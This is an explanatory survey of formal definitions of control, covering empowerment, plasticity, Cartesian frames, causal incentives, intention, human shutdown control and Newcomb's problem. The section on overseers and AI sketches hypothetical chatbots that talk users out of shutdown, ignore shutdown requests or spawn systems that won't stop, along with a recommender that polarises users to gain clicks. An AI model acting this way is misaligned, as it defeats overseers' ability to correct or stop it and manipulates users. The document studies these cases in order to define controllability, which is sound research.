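Someone who sits beside a light switch all evening without touching it could have turned the lamp off at any moment. To measure the control an agent could exercise, we have to look at what its available actions would do, regardless of which ones it takes.

*Empowerment* is the best-known measure of this kind. Its inventors proposed it in 2005, and Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as the most information an agent could send from its actuators to its sensors through the environment. For a single action A and the observation O′ that follows it,

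empowerment = max I(A;O′),

where the maximum is over all the probabilities with which someone could set A from outside. This is Ay and Polani's information flow with the most favourable choice of interventions. The sixteen-position dial carried only 0.86 bits when its owner nearly always left it at one setting, but its capacity is 4 bits however the owner uses it.

Klyubin and colleagues compare calculating empowerment to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Empowerment therefore depends on an agent's body and surroundings, not on its policy. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats the room only when the room is hot, has the same empowerment as one that works.

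### Counting the squares an agent can reach

When actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of an agent on a grid that can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. In the open it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Beside a wall it can reach four, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves have the same result as staying put, so it can reach only three squares, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

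To achieve 1.58 bits in the corner, the agent has to end up on each of the three squares equally often. If it chose its five actions equally often, it would stay put three-fifths of the time and transmit only 1.37 bits.

Over five steps the agent has 3,125 possible sequences of actions, but many of them end on the same square. In a 10 × 10 maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce from the 2005 work, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent could get from any square to any other, and its empowerment would be log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere, including in dead ends.

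Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Suppose the grid contains a box that the agent can push. If the agent senses the box's position as well as its own, its empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same square can leave the box in different places. If it can't sense the box, its empowerment is the same as if the box weren't there, even though it can still push the box.

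Empowerment has mixed results as a definition of control. The avalanche has none because it senses nothing, which seems right. But by the same reasoning, a person who could blow up a dam and would never learn what happened to the valley has none either. The obvious fix is to measure the information that reaches the target instead of the agent's sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for this by letting the "sensor" be any chosen part of the future state. The person then has up to 1 bit of empowerment, but an avalanche that might or might not have fallen also has up to 1 bit.

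### When a robot arm can move an object

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measured possible control over one object at a time. They worked with a simulated robot arm that learns by trial and error to pick things up. For most of its early training the arm is too far from the object to affect it. For each situation s, they estimated

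I(A;X′ | s),

where A is the arm's next action, chosen uniformly at random, and X′ is the object's next position. This can't exceed the arm's one-step empowerment over the object, which would use the best distribution of actions instead of a uniform one. They also proved that the distribution makes no difference to whether the amount is zero, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen.

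To estimate how much the arm can affect the object in a given situation, they trained a neural network to predict the object's next position, and the uncertainty of that prediction, from the situation and the action. They then compared its predictions for 64 random actions. If the predictions are all the same, the arm can't affect the object in that situation.

In the pick-and-place task, this score was higher for a situation in which the arm had influence than for one in which it had none in 97% of comparisons. Ranking by the simulator's contact sensors was right in 79% (counting ties as half), presumably because the arm can often reach an object that it isn't yet touching. The correct answers about influence came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in one step, so both figures depend on how accurate that rule is.

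Seitzer and colleagues then used the score in training. An arm rewarded only for influence over the object learned to grasp, lift and hold it in the air within about 2,000 attempts. When they added the score as a bonus to the ordinary reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without it. Training more often on past attempts in which the arm had more influence also sped up learning, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 over a standard method of choosing what to replay.

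These gains show that the measure finds situations worth learning from, but not that it measures control in any stricter sense, because an arm that could only knock the object across the table would also score well. The score depends on what the arm could do, so it is just as high when an arm beside the object moves away from it. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether a particular action was a cause.

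### Acting with one's eyes open

Klyubin and colleagues' calculation for several steps assumes that the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a panel has ten buttons. Each minute, one button, picked at random, will light a lamp, and an indicator shows which one. The agent then has to press a button. If it chose its button beforehand, the lamp lights a tenth of the time for every button it could have chosen, so its choice carries no information about the lamp. If it reads the indicator first, it can decide whether the lamp lights, so its choice can carry 1 bit.

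Capdepuy (2011), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, extended empowerment to agents that respond to what they see. His version is

max I(Aⁿ→Oⁿ),

the largest directed information from actions to observations that any policy in some set could produce. Ordinary mutual information won't do here, because it is symmetric and would also credit an agent that merely copied down what it saw.

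Under this formula, the agent that reads the indicator still gets 1 bit, but the agent that chose in advance now gets up to 0.47 bits. This is because directed information takes the indicator's reading into account even if the agent doesn't use it, and someone who knows both the live button and the agent's choice can tell whether the lamp will light.

The result also depends on which policies are in the set. If the set contains every possible policy, the formula measures possible control. If it contains only the agent's actual policy, there is nothing to maximise, and the formula measures the information that the agent's actions carry under that policy.

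### Plasticity, the same measure in reverse

Agents also differ in how open they are to influence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity*, for a given set of environments, as the largest directed information from its observations to its actions in any of them. A sprinkler on a timer has zero plasticity because nothing it could observe would change what it does.

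Ordinary directed information covers two whole histories from the first step. To ask how much of what a robot saw on Monday affects what it does on Friday, Abel and colleagues needed a version for separate stretches of time. Their *generalised directed information* from steps a to b of one sequence to steps c to d of another is

I(X_{a:b}→Y_{c:d}) = Σ I(X_{a:min(b,i)}; Yᵢ | X_{1:a−1}, Y_{1:i−1}),

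where the sum runs over i from a or c, whichever is later, to d. Each term measures what the first stretch, as far as it has gone, adds to the prediction of Yᵢ for someone who already knows everything in X before that stretch and everything in Y before step i. If the first stretch starts after the second has ended, the total is zero.

The first main result of "Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In the paper's model, the agent is a rule that turns the history so far into the next action, and the environment is a rule that turns it into the next observation. The proof swaps the names of actions and observations, which turns each rule into the other. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, her bets are his observations, so the amount by which she influences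 him is the amount by which he is open to her influence. The result reflects the model's equal treatment of both sides more than it reveals something new about agents. It does imply that if an environment ignores everything an agent does, no improvement to the agent can give it any empowerment.

The second result is a trade-off between an agent's empowerment and its plasticity. Over the same two stretches of time, they add up to the information that the actions and observations share, given what came before. Their sum therefore can't exceed the most information that either the actions or the observations could carry. Over ten steps with two possible actions, that is at most 10 bits. An agent that copies a fresh coin flip at each step has 10 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. An agent that chooses at random whether to press a button at each step, and sees a lamp that lights when the button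 is pressed and stays off otherwise, has 10 bits of empowerment and no plasticity.

Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light is random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not affect it. In the room at the other end, the lever determines the light, so the mouse learns nothing new by seeing it. They conclude that designers should balance an agent's capacity to learn from its environment (plasticity) with its capacity to affect it (empowerment), since an agent needs enough of the first to adapt and enough of the second to steer what happens.

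The trade-off applies only to an agent's actual policy, not to what the agent could do under another policy. If an agent's actions follow entirely from what it has seen, they add no information of their own, and its empowerment in this sense is zero. A reliable thermostat therefore has zero empowerment, the same result that made transfer entropy look wrong. The theorem limits how far actions can depend on what an agent sees while remaining unpredictable from it. A good regulator doesn't need to be unpredictable, so it may not face this trade-off.

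Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how an agent would behave if it tried to maximise plasticity. A *Bellman equation* gives the value of a situation as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. Theirs is

V(s,a) = max E[ log ( π(a′ | s,a,s′) / q(a′ | s,a) ) + γV(s′,a′) ],

where s and a are the last state and action, s′ and a′ are the next ones, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The maximum is over policies π, and q is the probability of the next action for someone who hasn't seen the new state. On average, the logarithm is the information that the new state provides about the next action. Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly updating the values leads to a single solution and that some policy without randomness is always among the best.

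In a world with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. Empowerment is zero for any policy without randomness. In a larger world, the agent could enter either an orderly room or one where every move led to a random square. It went to the random room, where it could control nothing but always had something new to react to. The work is preliminary, and Lucas and Precup note that policies with the same value under their equation can differ in total plasticity as Abel and colleagues define it.

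### Guarantees instead of averages

Mutual information is an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent can guarantee any outcome. Suppose a lamp does the opposite of its switch setting 10% of the time. The switch has a capacity of 0.53 bits, and a thousand such switches have about 530 bits, but nobody could guarantee that any particular lamp would be lit.

Scott Garrabrant's 2020 theory of Cartesian frames defines control in terms of what an agent can guarantee. A frame is a table with a row for each option open to the agent, a column for each way the environment might be, and the result in each cell. An agent can *ensure* a fact if some row makes it true in every column, and can *prevent* it if some row makes it false in every column. It *controls* the fact if it can do both. Here is the table for the lamp with one button.

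| Option | Lamp starts lit | Lamp starts dark |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | Lit | Dark |
| Always press | Dark | Lit |
| Press only if dark | Lit | Lit |
| Press only if lit | Dark | Dark |

Someone who can see the lamp has all four options and controls whether it ends up lit, while someone who can't see it has only the first two, neither of which guarantees a result.

Observation has a similar definition. A fact is *observable* if, for any two of the agent's options, the agent also has an option that gives the same result as the first when the fact is true and the same result as the second when it is false. With all four rows, whether the lamp starts lit is observable.

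No fact can be both controllable and observable, as long as the table has at least one column. If a fact were both, the agent would have an option that ensures it and another that prevents it. Because the fact is observable, the agent would also have an option that gives the preventing option's result if the fact is true and the ensuring option's result if it is false. Under that option, the fact would be true exactly when it was false, which is impossible. Thermostats are consistent with this because they observe the present temperature and control a later one.

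Any agent that controls a fact in this sense also has at least 1 bit of capacity, since it could choose the option that ensures the fact half the time and the option that prevents it the other half. The thousand unreliable lamps show that the reverse doesn't hold. Guarantees can be defined without probabilities, but they are fragile. If we add one column for a power cut, nobody can ensure that a lamp is lit, however unlikely power cuts are.

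An agent may be able to produce many effects without knowing which action produces which. For example, it might face sixteen buttons that each open a different one of sixteen doors. It can press one button or none, and every wiring of buttons to doors is equally likely.

| | Wiring held fixed | Wiring unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits | 1 bit |
| What the agent controls | Which door opens, if any | Only whether a door opens |

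With the wiring fixed, the agent has seventeen possible results. If the wiring can vary, each button is equally likely to open any door, so only the choice of whether to press makes a predictable difference. Salge and colleagues call the first calculation state-dependent empowerment and the second context-free empowerment, and show that context-free empowerment can never exceed the average state-dependent empowerment. Cartesian frames give the same two answers, depending on whether the table has a single column for the actual wiring or one for each possible wiring.

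So averages and guarantees give the same result for this agent, and we have to choose whether to count its ignorance as a limit on what it can do. We should count it when asking whether the agent can let a particular person out now, but probably not when deciding whether to leave it alone with the panel overnight, because it could learn. Suppose each press also shuts the door that was open before. An agent that can see the doors can then guarantee that the fifth door ends up open within sixteen presses, by trying each button in turn and stopping when that door opens. An agent that can't see the doors would also open the fifth one at some point, but it wouldn't know when to stop.

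## Controlling a system that makes its own choices

Drivers slow down for a speed camera if the town announces it, but not if the town installs it secretly. Under the causal definition, control depends on what happens when someone sets the controller's state, but here that depends on whether the drivers know about it. This problem doesn't arise with a lamp, because a lamp can't learn about its switch and start responding differently.

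### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

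The main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3.

Kenton and colleagues represent what the mouse would do in other worlds by adding a *mechanism variable* to the causal graph for each ordinary variable. An ordinary variable describes what happens on one trial, such as which way the mouse goes. Its mechanism variable describes the rule behind it, such as the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping or the chance that the cheese is on the right. Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn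 this. The mouse will start going left, so the graph has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy. The graph also has an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the policy, since a mouse that slipped 75% of the time should go left to end up on the right.

Further experiments can reveal the mouse's goal. If its final position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. The position is therefore only a means to its goal of getting the cheese.

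A thermostat fails this test because if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by trial and error similarly. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. But a program with fixed code would presumably pass if it could detect that the room was getting colder and try the opposite action.

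A system can regulate a variable without being an agent. A thermostat, for example, compensates for an open window but not for a change in the effects of its actions.

The results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph leaves out the mouse's choice, the method will label the mouse's position as the decision. The test also requires an experimenter to change mechanisms in ways the target can notice, which is easy in a simulation, hard with an ant, and impossible with a whole economy.

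### What a recommender gains by changing its user

Once we know that a system adapts, we can ask which variables it has a reason to control. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph that marks the agent's decision D and its utility U, the quantity it maximises. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

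E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where E is the expected value, given what the agent observes. On the left, the agent acts as it normally would, but X takes the value that d would have given it. The comparison isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends posts to a user and maximises clicks. Suppose polarising posts are less popular at first but make the user's opinions more extreme, and users with extreme opinions click more the following week.

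| Posts this week | Clicks this week | Opinions afterwards | Clicks next week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | Mild | 30 | 60 |
| Polarising | 20 | Extreme | 60 | 80 |

The recommender's best policy is to show polarising posts, which get 80 clicks. If it showed them but the user's opinions stayed as mild as under balanced posts, it would get only 20 + 30 = 50 clicks. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Without the change in opinions, balanced posts would be the better choice, with 60 clicks.

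Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the graph has a directed path from D through X to U, and that whenever such a path exists, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. The path has to start at the decision because the agent can't use X unless it can influence it. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even when it has no way to bring this about.

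To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. Changes in the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward. With the numbers above, polarising posts would earn 50 and balanced posts 60.

Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model comes from. If designers train it on past clicks, polarising posts may already have changed the opinions of some people in the data, in which case the model will learn to predict 80. The recommender's policy then depends on how people's opinions respond to posts, even though the ordinary graph looks the same. Everitt and colleagues had warned against this in their text and suggested training the model on posts offered individually, but their diagram doesn't show this requirement. Kenton and colleagues conclude that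 such diagrams are reliable only when no mechanism except an agent's policy depends on other mechanisms.

Even after a successful redesign, the recommender can still change opinions as a side effect. Under the causal definition, it therefore controls them to some extent, but it has no incentive to push them in any particular direction.

### Intended effects and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a similar comparison to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other action would make that action at least as good for the agent. If the user's opinions were guaranteed to become extreme anyway, the recommender could show balanced posts and get 30 + 60 = 90 clicks, which is more than 80, so it intends to make them extreme. If polarising posts also caused arguments in the user's family, guaranteeing the arguments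 would not make balanced posts any better for the recommender, so the arguments are a side effect.

This simple version fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she wouldn't donate for any one of these reasons alone. The full definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that would *jointly* make another action just as good, where every outcome in the set is needed. The set includes all three of her reasons but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

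An agent must also believe that it can affect what it intends. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender gets its viewing time whatever it shows, so it doesn't intend that viewing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that an intended outcome always lies on a path from the decision to the utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive. But the incentive concerns what optimal policies could gain or lose through a variable, while intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

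We can rarely inspect an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which we fix the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. The test agrees with the definition based on beliefs if the system always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it has something to gain. Real systems may not meet these conditions.

Intention is too narrow to define control. Ward and colleagues imagine that Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, but whether it burns is up to him, so it would be strange to say he had no control over it.

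### How control passes through an intermediary

Benson-Tilsen calls it *transmission* when, for example, a general controls soldiers by controlling how a commander directs them. His counterexample is someone who speeds up a piece of code without changing its results. This changes the code but not what it does to anything else, although people may use it differently because it is faster.

One limit on transmission is the information lost when orders are misheard. Suppose the general sends one of two orders with equal probability, the commander mishears 10% of them, and the soldiers mishear 10% of what the commander passes on and do what they hear. What the commander hears carries 0.53 bits of information about the order, but what the soldiers do carries only 0.32 bits. If the soldiers learn of the order only through the commander, they cannot recover the lost information.

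How much control the controller keeps also depends on what it passes on to the intermediary. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes setting a *goal* from the more general case of setting a *criterion*, which the intermediary applies when it acts. For example, someone who turns a thermostat's dial sets a criterion, and a general sets a goal by telling a commander to hold a bridge.

Kenton and colleagues' test seems to explain the difference. The commander will find another route if the usual road floods, whereas the thermostat won't adapt if its heater is rewired. A general who sets only a goal can control whether the army holds the bridge, even in circumstances nobody foresaw, but gives up control over the route. A general who also dictates the route controls that too, but only as long as the road is passable.

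A system can't control an outcome through an intermediary whose actions don't depend on what the system does. If the commander would have held the bridge whatever the general ordered, the general didn't control whether the army held it, even if the orders always matched the result. A request to a free person is harder to classify. Benson-Tilsen doesn't count it as the kind of control a superior has over a subordinate, because the person can refuse. But if the person agrees only because someone asked, the causal definition counts the request as control.

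Two parts of a system can also jointly have a kind of control that is hard to find in either part alone. In the *actor-critic* method of training AI systems, a critic is trained only to predict the reward for each action accurately, and an actor is trained only to choose actions the critic rates highly. Kenton and colleagues describe a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent and wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its reward. A coarser diagram that treats the pair as one agent shows the incentive.

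### Informing, ordering and manipulating

The same tools help with the disputed case of a message that changes what its listener believes. A weather report, an order and a lie can all have the same causal graph on a single occasion, in which the message affects the listener's belief and the belief affects the listener's action. They differ in the policies of the speaker and the listener.

One difference is whether the sender's policy depends on how the listener responds. Someone reading out a weather report would read the same report if listeners reacted differently. An officer would not give an order that was sure to produce the opposite action, and a liar would not tell a lie that nobody believed. But a good teacher also adapts to the listener, so this dependence isn't enough to identify manipulation.

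Asking whether the message depends on the facts isn't enough either. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a spy's signals lead enemy submarines into minefields. The signals depend on where the mines are, as an honest warning would.

Their test for intention works better. If the submarines were guaranteed to know where the mines were, an honest informant would have no reason to send a signal, but the spy would still want to mislead them. An informant wants the listener's belief to match the facts, while the spy wants the listener to take a particular action.

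An officer giving an order, like someone telling a lie, aims to make the listener act in a certain way. But an order can still work when the listener knows the sender's policy. Soldiers obey partly because they know what the officer wants. A lie usually fails once the listener learns that the sender would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. In a graph with mechanism variables, an order can work with an arrow from the sender's policy to the listener's policy, but a lie usually works only while that arrow is missing.

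| | What the sender aims at | Still works if the listener knows the sender's policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | A true belief | Yes |
| Ordering | An action | Yes |
| Lying | A belief or action, whatever the facts | Usually not |

Not all manipulation fits this pattern. Addictive posts hold the attention of people who know why they are seeing them. Here the graph for a single occasion may be different after all, because the posts affect users' behaviour without going through their judgement.

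### The controller who never steps in

Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* describes a controller who intervenes only if necessary. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. He watches Jones, and if he sees that Jones is about to decide otherwise, he will make him decide as Black wants. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt argues that Jones is responsible for what he did, even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

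Does Black control Jones? If we remove Black, Jones acts exactly as before, but if we give Black the opposite plan, Jones does the opposite. So whether Black makes a difference depends on which of these alternatives we compare with the actual case. Records of what happened would show no sign of his influence.

The answer is clearer under the regulation definition. Black senses what Jones is about to do, prefers a particular result and would correct any departure from it. The thermostat on the mild afternoon and the driver who coasts downhill ready to brake are in the same position, so if they are in control, Black is too.

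Jones still had some control, even though Black ensured the result. The case resembles the gunman with a second gunman in reserve. If we hold fixed that Black did nothing, what Jones does depends on what he decides, so Jones produced the result.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew a similar distinction in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Someone has *regulative control* over an action if they can perform it or do something else instead. They have *guidance control* if the action comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls. She steers to the right, and her instructor, who would have turned the car right if she hadn't, lets her. Sally has guidance control of the car but not regulative control, because she couldn't have made it go anywhere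 else. The same is true of Jones and his action.

Fischer and Ravizza test for guidance control by keeping the kind of process that actually led to the action and varying the person's reasons. If Jones had had a strong reason to do otherwise, his ordinary deliberation might have led him to a different decision. Black would then have intervened, but that doesn't count because it would have been a different process from Jones's deliberation.

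It is hard to say what counts as the same process. If we describe the actual process as "deliberation with Black standing by", it always leads to the same action, and Jones loses his guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza acknowledged that they had no general way to decide when two processes are the same kind. Halpern's rule of holding variables at their actual values offers a partial answer, since Black actually did nothing. But the rule works only in a graph that has separate variables for Jones's deliberation and Black's intervention, and this separation is the point in dispute.

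### When the target can influence the controller

A person who watches an AI system and can shut it down is in much the same position as Black. But Jones has no influence over Black's plan, whereas an AI system may be able to influence its overseer. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. It could talk the user out of shutting it down, or ignore a shutdown request and open a new window.

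Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, suggests that a controllable system is presumably one whose actions depend causally on its overseer's instructions. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a chatbot always shuts down when asked, but persuades users never to ask. If an experimenter forces the request, the chatbot stops, so the user seems to have control. But forcing the request removes the chatbot's influence over whether the user asks, which is how it kept itself running.

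Carey and Everitt therefore give three conditions. In these, H = 0 means the person requests shutdown, S = 0 means the system and any systems it has created shut down, and U is now the *person's* utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

- **Obedience:** P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. A request always leads to shutdown.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be worse off if the system continues.
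- **Caution:** the person's expected utility if the system shuts down is at least 0.

Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that a well-informed person would never dare to shut it down.

Together these conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks the system to stop, and an obedient system does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The person therefore does no worse than if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

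A system can also give people what they want without giving them control. In one version of the example, the chatbot manipulates the user's request, works out what the user really values, and does the opposite of what the user asked. It shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user came to value simply being obeyed, the chatbot would fail them every time, and the utility would be −1 instead of the 0 from shutting down.

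Carey and Everitt use such changes of mind to test for control. A system is *non-obstructive* if, after a change in the person's values and requests, the person would still do at least as well as if the system were shut down. They prove that a system is obedient and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that doesn't itself undermine vigilance. This is close to Dennett's 1984 idea that a controller can drive its target into whichever state the controller wants.

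A method called *utility indifference* compensates a system for being shut down, so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing a shutdown request. This is not enough to control the system, because it may still create other systems that won't shut down, and it has no incentive to tell the person what they need to know to be vigilant.

The conditions also allow some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might rightly let it continue, because the cure outweighs the harm. That person would control whether the system runs, but not whether they give it more computing power.

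Carey and Everitt define control by behaviour rather than by the system's intentions because behaviour is easier to test. But checking for vigilance and caution still requires knowing what is good for the person. Designers who knew that precisely could build a system to pursue it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown button. In practice, designers would have to use approximations, such as training systems to explain the consequences of their plans or to prefer actions that people can reverse. The theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and none of these approximations guarantees that the person will always ask for shutdown when they should.

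## Control through correlation: predictors, copies and shared computations

Someone who can shut down an AI system by pressing a button controls it through a chain of causes from the button to the machine. Benson-Tilsen's second definition left open whether one thing could also determine another evidentially or logically, without such a chain. The best test cases come from *decision theory*, the study of how an agent should choose. In these cases, a choice can match something it cannot affect.

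### Two copies in separate rooms

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can control events they have no causal interaction with. In his main example, you are a computer program in the following situation.

1. You are deterministic, so the same code with the same inputs always gives the same output.
2. Someone copies you exactly and gives both copies identical inputs, down to the whiteboard in each simulated room.
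3. The copies are so far apart that no signal from one could reach the other before it chooses.
4. Each copy can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money.

The first two premises imply that both copies will do the same thing. If they send the money, each gets $1,000,000, and if they don't, each gets $1,000. The third premise implies that neither choice causes the other. A copy that treats the other's choice as settled will therefore reason that taking the $1,000 leaves it $1,000 richer either way. Carlsmith thinks this is plainly a mistake, because the copies can't choose differently.

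To get from matching to control, Carlsmith needs one more premise, *compatibilism*, the view that a choice can be free even though earlier facts determine it. If you are free to write any word on your whiteboard, and the same word will appear on your copy's whiteboard, then you can choose what appears there. The argument also works for the past. Suppose someone stored a copy of you on Monday and you choose on Friday. If they later run the stored copy on Friday's inputs, it will do what you did. Carlsmith says that your choice settled what had been true all along, not that it *changed* anything about Monday, as replacing milk with juice changes what is in a fridge.

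Under the causal definition, however, neither copy controls the other, because if an engineer overrides one copy's output and makes it write "up", the other whiteboard doesn't change. The relation between the copies is also symmetrical, so if you control your copy, your copy controls you. Carlsmith accepts this and adds that neither of you is the other's puppet.

### A prediction made yesterday

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the copy with a predictor. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty.

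| Your choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The last column gives the average payoffs, based on the predictor's record. Someone who takes one box finds it full 99% of the time, so their average payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who takes both finds the opaque box full only 1% of the time, so their average payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But in each of the middle columns, where the contents are fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

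The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. If she is right with probability p, the two averages are equal when

1,000,000p = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000,

which gives p = 0.5005. An accuracy above 50.05% makes one box better on average. If half of all people take one box, a predictor who is right 50.05% of the time has less than a millionth of a bit of information about the choice, while one who is right 99% of the time has 0.92 bits.

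In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31% favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. Most of the others said they didn't know the problem well enough or hadn't made up their minds.

### What stays fixed when the choice varies

Whether your choice controls the prediction depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine you choosing differently. Three decision theories give three answers.

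*Evidential decision theory* holds fixed only what you already know. It compares P(full | one box) with P(full | two boxes). These are 99% and 1%, so your choice makes a large difference. This standard is close to the weakest definition of control, which requires only prediction, but the two differ for the barometer. Its reading predicts the storm, but a person's decision to push the needle down doesn't, unless people tend to push needles before storms. So even under evidential decision theory, nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle.

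*Causal decision theory* holds fixed everything your physical act doesn't cause. It compares P(full | do(one box)) with P(full | do(two boxes)). These are equal because the predictor finished yesterday, so on this theory your choice doesn't control whether the box is full.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* also uses interventions, but it intervenes on the output of your decision function, the rule that turns your beliefs and goals into a choice. In the causal graph, a variable for this output replaces your predisposition as the common cause of your act and the prediction. Setting it to "one box" changes both your act and the predictor's model of you, and raises the chance of a full box to 99%. Everything that doesn't depend on the function's output stays fixed.

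Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both must show 7336 if they work properly. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. They call the relation between the two answers *subjunctive dependence*. It includes causal dependence as a special case, so the avalanche still controls the village. It also includes logical dependence, where the same computation determines both outcomes.

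| Theory | What changes with the choice | What stays fixed | Does the choice control the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Everything the choice is evidence about | What the agent already knows | Yes |
| Causal | The effects of the physical act | The prediction and the contents of the box | No |
| Functional | The decision function's output and whatever depends on it | Everything else, including mere correlations | Yes |

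The idea has several forerunners. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher sketched computational models of choice to show that genuine choices can exist in a deterministic world, and applied them to Newcomb's problem. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky represented the decision-maker as a computational process that may be correlated with others.

Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, asked how an agent could control a program that has no inputs. His version of Newcomb's problem is a program that contains both the agent and the predictor. The predictor's code can look nothing like the agent's, as long as both always give the same output. The program's payout already follows from its code, so there is no setting to adjust. But the agent can prove a statement of this form:

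If I output 1, the program pays $1,000,000, and if I output 2, it pays $1,000.

The agent then outputs 1. It usually can't work out the payout in advance, but it can make "I output 1" true by outputting 1, and the payout follows. Nesov calls this *ambient control* because the agent acts through every place where it can infer consequences of its decision. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) similarly gives an agent a component that searches for proofs that two programs have the same output.

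### The case for taking both boxes

Causal theorists say that you should take both boxes, because the predictor has gone and the box is already either full or empty. A friend who could see inside it would tell you that taking both would leave you richer, whatever it contained, so you don't need to ask. David Lewis described the alternative as "managing the news", which means choosing an act because you would be glad to learn that you had done it, even though it does nothing to cause the good news.

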